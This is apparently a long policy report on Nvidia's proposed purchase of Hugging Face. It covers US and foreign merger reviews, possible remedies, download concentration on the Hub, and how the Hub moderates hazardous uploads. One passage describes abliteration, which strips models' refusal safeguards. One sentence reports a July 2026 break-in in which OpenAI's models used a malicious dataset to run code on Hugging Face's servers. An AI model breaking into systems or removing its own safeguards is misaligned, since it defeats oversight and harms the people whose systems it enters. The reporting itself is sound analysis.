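The US Justice Department has been asking about several of these points. Reuters, as relayed by Stan, cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting on 28 October that officials were looking into whether Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and a way to hurt its rivals. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) says officials were also asking how the purchase might affect Hugging Face's own competitors. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, so the account of those questions still rests on Reuters' two sources.

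Hugging Face's competitors in model hosting need Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia could give the Hub's hosting service earlier deliveries or lower prices than they get. Nvidia would then be using its power over chips to strengthen the Hub, rather than using the Hub to sell chips.

Officials have raised a similar concern in their wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether the company pressured customers. According to 鲍, officials are examining whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations on condition that they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. They have also examined its purchases of Run:ai, which makes software for using AI chips more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers.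 SchedMD is especially relevant because Nvidia also promised to keep its software open.

Stan reports that the department has separately asked whether Nvidia structured its $20 billion Groq deal as a licence to avoid a merger review. If investigators found that Nvidia had used one product to push another, that would be evidence about how it is likely to act with the Hub. But as 鲍 points out, an investigation isn't proof of wrongdoing and need not lead to a lawsuit.

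The department declined to comment on the case, but told Reuters it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That statement is a poor guide to the outcome. Nvidia's lawyers could read it as a sign that officials don't want to obstruct a leading American company, but it could equally mean that officials want to protect competition in the industry.

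As of 29 October, the US Justice Department had not publicly announced a challenge to the purchase or a second request, the formal demand for documents that extends the waiting period, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The Taiwanese news report concluded that officials were still at the stage of asking questions.

The lack of public reports of a second request is weak evidence that none exists, because US agencies keep merger filings confidential. The public normally learns of a request only if a company discloses it or someone leaks it. The timetable is slightly more informative. Nvidia signed the agreement on 2 September and allowed until as late as June 2027 to close, far longer than a 30-day wait requires, so it probably expected a long review from the start.

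### Reviews outside the United States

Neither the European Commission nor the UK's Competition and Markets Authority appears to have announced a review. The Commission probably hasn't because Hugging Face is small. EU rules normally cover a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales of more than €100 million, even under the lower of two tests, and Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million worldwide. A national authority with jurisdiction can refer a smaller deal to the Commission, as Italy did in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which the Commission approved without conditions.

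The British authority has more room to act. Since 2025 it has been able to investigate the purchase of a small company if the buyer has large sales in Britain and at least a third of a British market. Companies don't have to notify it in advance, and it can open a case up to four months after a deal closes and becomes public. It could still step in after Nvidia had taken over the Hub.

France is conducting an antitrust investigation into Nvidia's conduct, separate from this purchase. It is unclear whether French or Chinese merger authorities are reviewing the deal. Hugging Face may be too small to trigger a compulsory filing in either country, though China's regulator can demand one for deals below its normal thresholds.

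### What a regulator could require

The Justice Department could ask a court to block the purchase, or allow it on condition that Nvidia sell part of Hugging Face. The obvious part to sell would be the hosted inference service, where Hugging Face most directly chooses between chips. But the service's new owner would still depend on Nvidia to send it visitors from the Hub, so the sale might achieve little without further rules.

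A consent decree would fit better, and the department has used one for a similar problem. In 2011 it let Google buy ITA, whose software many airlines and travel websites used for flight searches. Google agreed to keep licensing the software to other travel companies for five years, to wall off their confidential data, and to accept a formal complaints process.

A decree for the Hub could forbid Nvidia from considering who made a chip in ranking or routing, and require it to publish changes to its ranking and routing formulas before they took effect. It could also set a maximum wait for reviews of rival chipmakers' code and bar Nvidia's sales staff from seeing download records and unreleased designs.

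An independent monitor, paid by Nvidia and answerable to the department, could check some of these rules quite precisely. To test routing, the monitor could apply the published rule to a sample of last month's requests, with each provider's chips hidden, and check whether it chose the same providers. For code reviews, the monitor could compare how long AMD's and Nvidia's contributions waited, and much of that information is already public in the Transformers project's records. The wall around confidential data would be much harder to police, because computer logs show who opened a file but not whom they told about it.

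The decree would need exact measures, because people can disagree about what equal treatment means when chips differ in speed and price. Inside the Suits proposes to ask, a year after closing, whether people can still upload, download and serve a model built for AMD or Intel chips "on equal footing". That is the right question for a journalist, but a court would need to know how long a delay or how large a difference in speed counts as unequal.

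Nvidia could also bind itself without a decree. When the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, Time Warner's Turner division offered about 1,000 television distributors an irrevocable right, lasting seven years, to go to arbitration if they couldn't agree on a price. The judge gave that offer weight when he rejected the department's case in 2018. A similar offer from Nvidia would give rival chipmakers and inference providers a right they could enforce themselves, which its present promises don't.

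Merger conditions can still fail. In 2010 the US Justice Department allowed Live Nation to merge with Ticketmaster under a decree that banned the merged company from retaliating against concert venues that used other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department concluded that the company had repeatedly broken that rule, and had the decree extended. Some venues had been afraid to complain, and a small inference provider that depended on Nvidia for chips might be too.

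Governments can also make conflicting demands. According to Game Industry Library (2026), Chinese regulators have preliminarily found that Nvidia broke the terms on which they approved its purchase of Mellanox, because it supplied China with weaker products to comply with American export controls. If China approved the Hugging Face deal on condition that Chinese developers kept full access to the Hub, a new American restriction could leave Nvidia unable to obey both governments.

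## How much open-weight distribution depends on the Hub

Nvidia would gain little by favouring its own chips on the Hub if developers could easily move their models elsewhere. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a paper on how model-hosting sites govern what people upload, described the Hub as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy when it held about 300,000 models. The Hub now holds ten times as many, but its size alone doesn't make it hard to replace.

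Researchers can't say what share of open-weight distribution goes through the Hub, because they can count its downloads but not the copies people get elsewhere. They can show which models and developers account for the Hub's traffic, which gives some idea of who could leave.

### A few models get nearly all the downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the longest record, covering weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used internal logs that the public can't see. The logs make their counts more precise than anyone else's, but after the deal closes, Nvidia would decide whether researchers get such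 logs again.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Then Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that hobbyists could adapt at home, and thousands of people began publishing their own versions. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than 50%. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, this time in Alibaba's Qwen models and those of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

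Downloads are spread far more unevenly across models than across developers. By August 2026, according to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of the Hub's model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Even among the 3,000 most popular models on 9 July 2026, the top 100 accounted for 53.4% of the group's downloads, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

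Most models on the Hub get few likes. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) listed all 2.67 million public models on the Hub on 28 February 2026. About 967,000 were at least six months old and larger than roughly 300 megabytes, and only 7% of those had two or more likes.

Longpre and colleagues attributed 49.6% of all downloads to a group of 2,875 models, which included every model that made the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. Hugging Face (2026) appears to have taken the number from them, but its spring report incorrectly gives it as the share of the top 200 models.

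This concentration makes the Hub easier to replace than its 3 million models suggest. A rival could cover 99% of downloads by copying about 44,000 repositories. If each held 16 gigabytes, like the university laboratory's model described earlier, they would take up about 710 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, that would cost around $14,000 a month, which AMD could easily afford.

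The remaining 2.9 million models would be harder to save because nobody has much reason to copy them. Most are probably failed experiments and near-duplicates, but a speech model for a language with few speakers might have 60 downloads and not be publicly available anywhere else.

### Chinese, American and Nvidia models

Chinese developers overtook American ones on the Hub in 2025, though estimates of their share vary widely. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models from well-known developers between November 2023 and March 2026, and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones.

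| Source | Downloads counted | Chinese share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of model created between August 2024 and August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face's spring report | "The past year", as of March 2026, with no method given | 41% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The first and last rows differ mainly because the studies treat modified models differently. If a volunteer in Brazil compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, Longpre and colleagues credit that version to an unaffiliated user in the national shares above. Such users and international online groups together account for 57.6% of downloads in their recent sample. Lambert and Brand mostly leave such versions out. They also exclude image generators, which hobbyists have made in great numbers. The higher figure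 is the better measure of whose original work people build on, though it covers only language models.

Derivative models show the same shift. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times the total for Meta, with another 180 to 210 appearing every day.

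Nvidia publishes a lot on the Hub but has a modest audience. The 500 models and 250 datasets cited in Huang's announcement are a conservative count. AI World, which tracks the Hub, found that Nvidia passed 1,000 public repositories in June, and Nvidia gives the same round number on its open-source page. That is still less than 0.02% of everything on the site. Nvidia can be the "largest contributor" only among companies or similar organisations, because one volunteer, TheBloke, uploaded thousands of compressed models before he stopped in 2024.

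Nvidia's language models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. Over almost the same period DeepSeek had 118 million and OpenAI 79 million, and Qwen had 153.6 million in February alone. These totals favour developers of small models, which are cheap to run and therefore popular, so Lambert and Brand also calculate a score that compares models of similar size and age:

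RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) ÷ *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

*D* is the number of downloads model *m* has *t* days after release. *C*₁₀ is the same count for the tenth most downloaded model in *m*'s size class, *b*. For example, among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-placed model had about 24,000 downloads after a week. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000, so it scored about 7.

Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super scored 17 after a week and still scored 11 after two months. By this measure, it was one of the most successful launches of any large model. Nvidia therefore has a popular model on the Hub, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that as the owner it could advertise its models there.

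AMD uses the Hub largely to showcase its hardware, and the deal would make its competitor Nvidia the Hub's owner. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, well ahead of any other organisation, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on Hugging Face's summer report. Many are versions tuned for the publisher's own chips. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original model with more than 100 billion parameters.

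### Why a download isn't a user

The Hub counts file requests as downloads, and many of these requests are automated. When programmers change software, automatic tests often fetch a small model to check that everything still works. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, used an old Meta model called OPT-125M in such tests, so its downloads continued although hardly anyone used it for anything else. Friedman's most downloaded model, with 255 million downloads, is a small one that converts sentences into numbers so that computers can search them. Software fetches it repeatedly without anyone choosing it each time.

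Longpre and colleagues excluded many automated downloads by counting only those in the year after a model's release. This also excluded some real use, since a hospital, for example, may rely on the same model for three years.

Download counts can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once and copies it to 5,000 of its own servers can count as one download. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, and someone who uses a model through a hosted service never downloads it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, produced 27.2% of the open-model text on the service OpenRouter by January, without a comparable surge in downloads.

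Download counts are also a poor guide to how much models of different sizes are used. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all historical downloads among models of known size, and those above 100 billion account for 1%, 华尔街见闻 reports. But a company might download a very large model once and use it to answer a million people's questions, while test software might download a small model a million times without anyone using it.

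Likes and downloads are only loosely correlated. Across 66,909 models, Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Download counts are better evidence of trends than of market shares. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of open-model text on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months, which fits the trend in downloads. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter too unusual to rely on, because its users favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. But the two measures have different flaws, so they are unlikely to show the same large shift by accident.

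### Where else people can get models

Developers already have many ways to distribute weights without Hugging Face. Most of the alternatives do one part of the Hub's job.

| Source | What people can get there | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope, run by Alibaba | Most major Chinese models, many foreign ones, datasets and demonstration apps | A large following outside China |
| GitHub, owned by Microsoft | Code, documentation and small models | Room for large files: release files must be under 2 gigabytes each |
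| Kaggle, owned by Google | Datasets, notebooks and models, including Google's Gemma | The Hub's range of models, and default support in most software |
| Ollama's library | Compressed models that run on a personal computer with one command | Datasets and, usually, the full-precision weights people want for further training |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud catalogues | Selected models, ready to run on the company's machines | Open uploading, since the cloud company picks the models |
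| Developers' own sites | Their own models | Visitors who don't already know about them, and anyone else to pay for traffic |
| Mirrors | The Hub's files at another address | Independence, when the mirror fetches files from the Hub on request |
| Peer-to-peer networks | Any file that enough people keep sharing | Reliable speed, corrections, and proof of who made the file |

ModelScope is the closest thing to a full replacement for the Hub. It has accounts, model pages, a download library and free hosting, and vLLM users can fetch models from it by changing one setting. Chinese laboratories could therefore leave the Hub more easily than anyone else, although they would lose much of their foreign audience. American companies and government agencies might hesitate to make Alibaba, which runs ModelScope, their main supplier.

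Well-known developers can also release a model without a hosting site. In 2023 the French company Mistral published its first model by posting a peer-to-peer link on X, and thousands of people found it. But Mistral also put the model on the Hub, because a social media post is hard to find six months later.

A few software makers control some of the Hub's traffic and could easily move it elsewhere. LM Studio is an app for running models on a personal computer, and ComfyUI is a program for making images. In the year to August 2025, accounts associated with the two took 21.8% of downloads of recent models. Many of these users pick a model inside the app and may never visit Hugging Face's website. If both developers pointed their software at another host in an update, more than a fifth of those downloads could move without users doing anything.

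The alternatives also depend partly on Hugging Face. LM Studio, Ollama and many similar programs rely wholly or partly on code from llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on ordinary computers, with or without an accelerator. Georgi Gerganov started the project in 2023, and he and his team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. The code remains free for anyone to use, but after the deal closes Nvidia would employ the people who know it best and who decide which contributions to accept for AMD, Intel and Apple chips.

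### What a fork could take with it

Delangue has told worried users that anyone can fork Hugging Face's open source, an answer that is strongest for software of this kind. Besides Transformers and llama.cpp, the company maintains Diffusers for image models, Datasets for loading training data, and a library that fetches files from the Hub. Most of this code is under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, so a fork could start with every feature the original had at the time, though it would need a new name.

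Companies have forked open-source software quickly when enough money was at stake. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, dropped its open-source licence. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. AMD, Intel and Google would have similar reasons to pay for a fork of Transformers if Nvidia neglected their chips. Eric Hartford, Dolphin's creator, expects that kind of neglect. He told Fortune that Nvidia's ownership would give the library's maintainers an unnatural bias towards the company, unlike the "natural bias" they have had because so many people use its chips.

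But unlike Redis users, who already kept their data on their own servers, Hugging Face's users keep much of theirs on the company's servers. The website's code also isn't open source, so a group that wanted to replace the Hub would have to write its own before moving any models.

Next it would need the weights. Anyone can download them, but the right to republish them depends on the licence. Apache 2.0 and similar licences allow republishing, and models with broadly open licences accounted for 55.1% of downloads in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Models with no documented licence accounted for another 31.2%. Republishing those without permission would be legally risky, and many of their makers are hobbyists who no longer answer messages.

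Millions of scripts and tutorials refer to models by their Hub names, which include the developer's account name. These links are a smaller obstacle to switching sites than they seem, because users can already point Hugging Face's software to another site by changing one setting. If a new site kept the same names, most old scripts would work there unchanged, and a forked library could make the new address the default.

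On the Hub, people trust that the account called Qwen belongs to Alibaba. A new site would also have to stop an impostor from registering that name and uploading malware under it, so its staff would need to check thousands of organisations and individuals. They could not copy an organisation's private repositories or a gated model's list of approved users, and a copied like count would mean little without the accounts behind it.

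Discussions on the Hub help people find and fix problems with models. Under a popular model, for example, users report that the compressed version fails on long documents or that a setting in the original upload was wrong, and the developer often replies with a fix. Outsiders could archive these public pages, but participants wouldn't get notifications from the new site, so most conversations would end.

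Researchers have already copied one of the Hub's most valuable records, which shows which models were built from which. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the descriptions of 1.86 million models and used the Hub's parent-model labels to draw their family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. The trees help people trace a fault or a licence from one model to the next. In 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs whose licences could be compared, the licences differed, sometimes because the child's maker had dropped a restriction that the parent's licence required them to keep.

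Laufer and colleagues published their data, so a new site could start with their family trees of models. But the labels that identify a model's parent are voluntary, and they point to pages on the Hub. If half of a model's descendants moved and half stayed, each site would show an incomplete family unless the sites shared records.

Free downloads would be the most expensive part of the Hub to replace. Qwen models were downloaded 153.6 million times in February 2026. If each download had transferred 1.2 gigabytes, the size of one of the smallest Qwen models, the traffic would have cost about $1.8 million at 1 cent per gigabyte, a low price for bulk traffic. The true figure could be much lower, since many requests fetch only a small file, or higher, since many Qwen models are bigger. Google could easily afford this, but a group of volunteers would need a rich sponsor, and users would want to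 know what that sponsor expected in return.

So Delangue's reply should reassure AMD more than it reassures the university laboratory. AMD can fork the libraries, host its own models and send its customers to them. The laboratory can download its weights in an hour, but it can't take its followers, its place in the search results or its free traffic. Users like the laboratory would probably stay even if they disliked what Nvidia did, unless a large company had already built an alternative for them.

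### Whether developers have started to leave

The Hub's headline totals can't show whether the September announcement drove users away. Hugging Face published its newest count on 30 November in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026). According to 鲍's account of the report, users created about 2 million repositories (models, datasets and apps) in the first ten months of 2026. Eight of those months came before the announcement, so the total could hide even a sharp fall in the autumn.

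The same report contains one sign of continued activity. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month and nearly 19,000 in under three months. At least some of the later likes must have come after Nvidia confirmed the deal, which shows that users were still visiting. But users have little reason to leave before their favourite developers do.

Developers who leave the Hub may also be hard to spot. They seldom delete old models, because that would break other people's software, and a cautious laboratory would start by uploading each new model to two sites. Comparing where the few hundred most popular developers first published their models before and after 3 September would help reveal departures. Lambert and Brand have recorded the download total of every public model on the Hub each day since July 2025, so the Hub data needed for that comparison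 may already exist. The rest would have to come from ModelScope and the smaller hosts.

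## How the Hub handles hazardous models and datasets, and what a new owner could change

Developers who stay on the Hub have to follow its content rules, which Nvidia would write and enforce after closing.

The rules are harder to apply to a model than to a photograph, which a moderator can judge by looking at it. A model is a file of numbers that might write a poem for one user and a computer virus for another. *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, the 2023 paper that described the Hub as a potential chokepoint, calls this one of the trickiest problems any platform has faced, because a model can be both content and an open-ended tool.

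### One upload, from the scan to the appeal

Suppose a pseudonymous user takes a capable open-weight language model, removes its tendency to refuse harmful requests, trains it further on records of computer break-ins, and uploads it under a name that advertises it for hacking.

Hugging Face automatically scans the files for known viruses, passwords the uploader left in by mistake, and programs hidden among the weights. Many older models use the pickle file format, which can run code on the computer that opens it. Hugging Face recommends a newer format, safetensors, which holds only numbers. The company began scanning in 2021 and later added a scanner from the security firm Protect AI, whose results users can see before they download, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository*.

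The hacking model passes every scan because the scanners check whether a file would attack the person who downloads it, not what a model could help that person do to others. Even a file that fails a scan usually stays available with a warning label.

No member of staff has to approve the upload, so the model is public within minutes. The uploader's one duty beforehand is to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes this rule on its page *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face adopted the duty, which doesn't cover hacking, after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about the company's compliance with Australian rules.

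The next step depends on someone complaining. A user can click "Report the repository", choose a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describe the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. That works well for a licence dispute, which the uploader may be able to fix, but badly for a woman who has found a model that generates naked pictures of her, because the people using it could read her complaint. She can email the company's safety team instead.

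Staff then review the report. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the actions they may take, which range from asking the uploader for changes to closing the account. The actions differ mainly in whether people can still find the model and download it.

| Action | Can people still find it? | Can they still download it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the uploader to change it | Yes | Yes |
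| Add a "Not For All Audiences" tag | Yes, after clicking past a warning | Yes |
| Unrank it | Probably only by searching or following a link | Yes |
| Disable it | The page stays up with a notice | No |
| Delete it or close the account | No | No |

The rule relevant to the hacking model bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The uploader's description matters under this rule because it is evidence of what the model was designed for. If the uploader responds to the complaint by renaming the model "security research assistant", staff have less of that evidence, even though the weights are just as dangerous.

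An uploader whose model or dataset is disabled can appeal by emailing Hugging Face's legal team. The company promises to review the complaint and respond, though ConductAtlas found no deadline for doing so. Users in the EU can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Copyright complaints have a separate procedure. If the uploader files a valid counter-notice, the person who complained has 14 US business days to take legal action.

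### Who controls a gate

A new model does not require users to request access unless its developer turns that setting on. Users who then request access and share their contact details are approved automatically, unless the developer chooses to review requests manually. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, developers can add questions to the request form, and they always grant access to individuals rather than whole organisations. They can also withdraw a person's access later, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains.

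Hugging Face stays out of individual access decisions. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user complained that Meta had approved them for a Llama model on Meta's own site but not on the Hub. Another user replied that Meta's employees make those choices.

An automatic gate records who accepted the terms, but it does little to stop a determined person, who can give a throwaway email address and claim to work at a university. Manual approval can be stricter if the developer investigates applicants, but few volunteers have time to do that. A developer who is the source of the hazard also has no reason to screen applicants carefully.

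### Hacking, biology and removed safeguards

The Hub hosts models closely similar to the hypothetical hacking model. In July 2026 it had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Abliteration removes a small part of a model that controls whether it refuses a request. Andrew Arditi and colleagues described that mechanism in 2024, and free software now automates the removal.

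Hugging Face doesn't appear to ban models merely because someone has removed their safeguards. People can have legitimate reasons to want such a model. A security team may need one that will attack its own test network, and a crime novelist may want one that doesn't lecture. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the removal tools, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine", while Arditi said he felt torn.

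The company did remove one such model in early October, a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for "offensive cyber". But the same account kept another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 on the Hub behind a gate, and other accounts still offered models advertised for hacking. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The advertising can't explain it, because models with similar advertising stayed up. The most likely explanation is that staff act on the models people complain about and don't search for the rest.

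Removing these models would reduce the danger by less than their names suggest. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. That ability comes from the original model. Abliteration makes the model less likely to refuse, and a skilled criminal could do that at home. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but distinguishes between a criminal making one copy and a website offering it to everybody. He is right about people with little skill, who are the most likely to give up if the ready-made version disappears.

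The Hub's rules have clauses on hacking and malware but apparently none on models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Hugging Face could rely on its ban on illegal content or on a broader clause, described in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, that lets it moderate new kinds of content when advances in AI create new risks. But a biology laboratory can't tell in advance from either one what it may publish, so developers have had to decide for themselves. For example, the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA and released in 2025, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

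### What Hugging Face has done in past cases

The best-known early case is GPT-4chan. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, trained an open model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He published the model on the Hub and let bots post its output on the board. Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads, after people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times. Delangue discussed the decision on the model's page, which stayed up with an explanation. The moderation was unusually open, but other people had already put copies elsewhere.

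Sexual images of real people have since become a much larger problem. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) searched the names, descriptions and tags of models on the Hub and Civitai, a site for image models. It found almost 35,000 variants that imitated identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The study can't show how many sexual images people made, and it would have missed variants with innocent names.

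Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Volunteers who were archiving the site uploaded many to the Hub, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000. It identified them using a spreadsheet of deleted models that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, provided. The models were still up more than a week after that story. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a second publication then sent Hugging Face a list of model addresses, and the company removed only some of the models and didn't ban the main uploaders.

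These cases show that stricter rules on one site can push hazardous models onto another. They also show how much Hugging Face relied on outsiders to find violations of its policy. Hugging Face had the files and could have searched for the same names that the 404 Media reporter had in a spreadsheet.

The problem soon spread to Spaces, the Hub's demonstration apps. In *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a woman and a short, plain request to undress her. Seven complied. They also used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% had any check on the output, and none checked the user's request or picture.

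To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests. The Spaces generated no images and returned an error message to every user. In one week the researchers collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 53 requests) involved a minor.

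Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But it could be too high, since a user who gets an error may reword the same request several times. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even if the true share of sexual requests were half of 73%, it would be hard to call this occasional misuse of a general tool.

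The audit had political consequences within days. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the French media regulator. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), US Senator Maggie Hassan asked Delangue how many such tools he had found and removed. She noted that Hugging Face had reportedly admitted a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but said it couldn't technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

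Hugging Face may be right about that, because Spaces run code that thousands of people wrote. But it doesn't need to watch every request to find the worst tools. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce these images and ran it on Spaces, according to an update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Hugging Face could run something similar on every popular image-editing Space each week.

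Malicious files are a separate danger because they harm the Hub's own users. In 2024 Protect AI found thousands of them. One model, falsely labeled as coming from the genetics company 23andMe, contained hidden code that searched for passwords to Amazon's cloud service. Users downloaded it thousands of times before Hugging Face deleted it. Another model tried to open a remote connection to the user's computer, but *Some Models Pose Security Risk* noted that it may have been a security researcher's experiment. In February 2025 researchers found two malicious models that the Hub's scanners had missed because the files were compressed in an unusual way, according to heise.

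An attacker can also use an upload against Hugging Face itself. Gizmodo (2026) reported that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software to run code on one of the company's servers.

Disputes over datasets more often concern consent or copyright. In November 2024 a Hugging Face employee published a million posts from the social network Bluesky and withdrew them after users objected. Other people responded by uploading larger collections. In April 2025 a user uploaded about 12.6 million works from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. The non-profit that runs the archive sent a copyright notice, and Hugging Face disabled the dataset, but the uploader contested the notice and tried to post the collection elsewhere.

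### What removal achieves once copies exist

Suppose 3,000 people downloaded the hypothetical hacking model before Hugging Face disabled it. Their copies still work. Four users have uploaded compressed versions under other names, and one has posted the original to ModelScope. Hugging Face can remove the compressed versions if it finds them, but it can't delete the copy on ModelScope or those on people's hard drives.

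Removal still makes the model harder to get. It disappears from search results, scripts that fetch it stop working, and nobody can run it through the Hub's hosted inference. Anyone who wants it has to know its name and trust a stranger's copy, which could contain malware. These obstacles may stop a teenager, though not a professional criminal, and stopping teenagers matters a great deal when the model makes naked pictures of classmates.

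The effect of removing a hazardous model depends heavily on speed. Most models on the Hub never reach 200 downloads, so removal within the first hour might leave only a few copies. If staff wait until a journalist contacts them, the model may already have spread.

Hugging Face could also make it harder to upload the same file again. Its storage system already compares pieces of files to avoid storing duplicates, and the same method could recognise most exact copies of a disabled model. Compressing or retraining the model would change its weights and defeat the check. Uploaders can also leave out the label naming the parent model, so staff would have to identify many derivatives by testing how they behave.

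Many of the image models that imitate a person are small add-ons to a general model, and anyone with 20 photographs of that person can make one. Deleting an add-on and every copy of it therefore protects the person only until someone makes another.

### What the law requires of a host

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects websites from liability for illegal material that users post, as long as the sites don't know about it. Once the Hub receives a precise enough complaint, it has to act promptly or risk losing that protection. The Act doesn't require the Hub to monitor everything, but the Hub must give uploaders reasons when it removes, disables or demotes their content for breaking the law or its rules, and provide a way to appeal.

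Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties under the Act, including yearly risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. The Hub is probably far below that threshold, with 18 million users worldwide by Huang's count, although the Act also counts visitors without accounts. It might reach the threshold if it attracted the 100 million AI builders Delangue wants.

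The maximum fine is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, or about $9 million on Hugging Face's turnover of $150 million. If regulators counted Nvidia's sales after the purchase, the limit could approach $28 billion, though it isn't settled whether they may. Even a small chance of a fine that size would probably make Nvidia's lawyers quicker to remove doubtful models.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, along with systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the objection that the ban won't address the problem, because the tools are hosted on the Hub and needn't be apps.

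The objection is weaker for Spaces than for weights. A Space that digitally undresses people is effectively an app. The ban applies more clearly to its creator than to Hugging Face, but a Space that breaks the ban would almost certainly count as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, so Hugging Face would have to act on a complaint. The maker of a file of weights could argue that it isn't an AI system, because EU law distinguishes models from systems and the file can't produce a picture until somebody loads it into another program, and a court may have to decide.

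American law focuses on the images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gives websites 48 hours to remove an intimate image, including an AI-generated one, after a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced that duty since May 2026. The Act probably covers the Hub because the Hub hosts what users post. If so, the Hub would have to remove such an image from a model's page on request, but the Act doesn't require it to remove the model that made the image.

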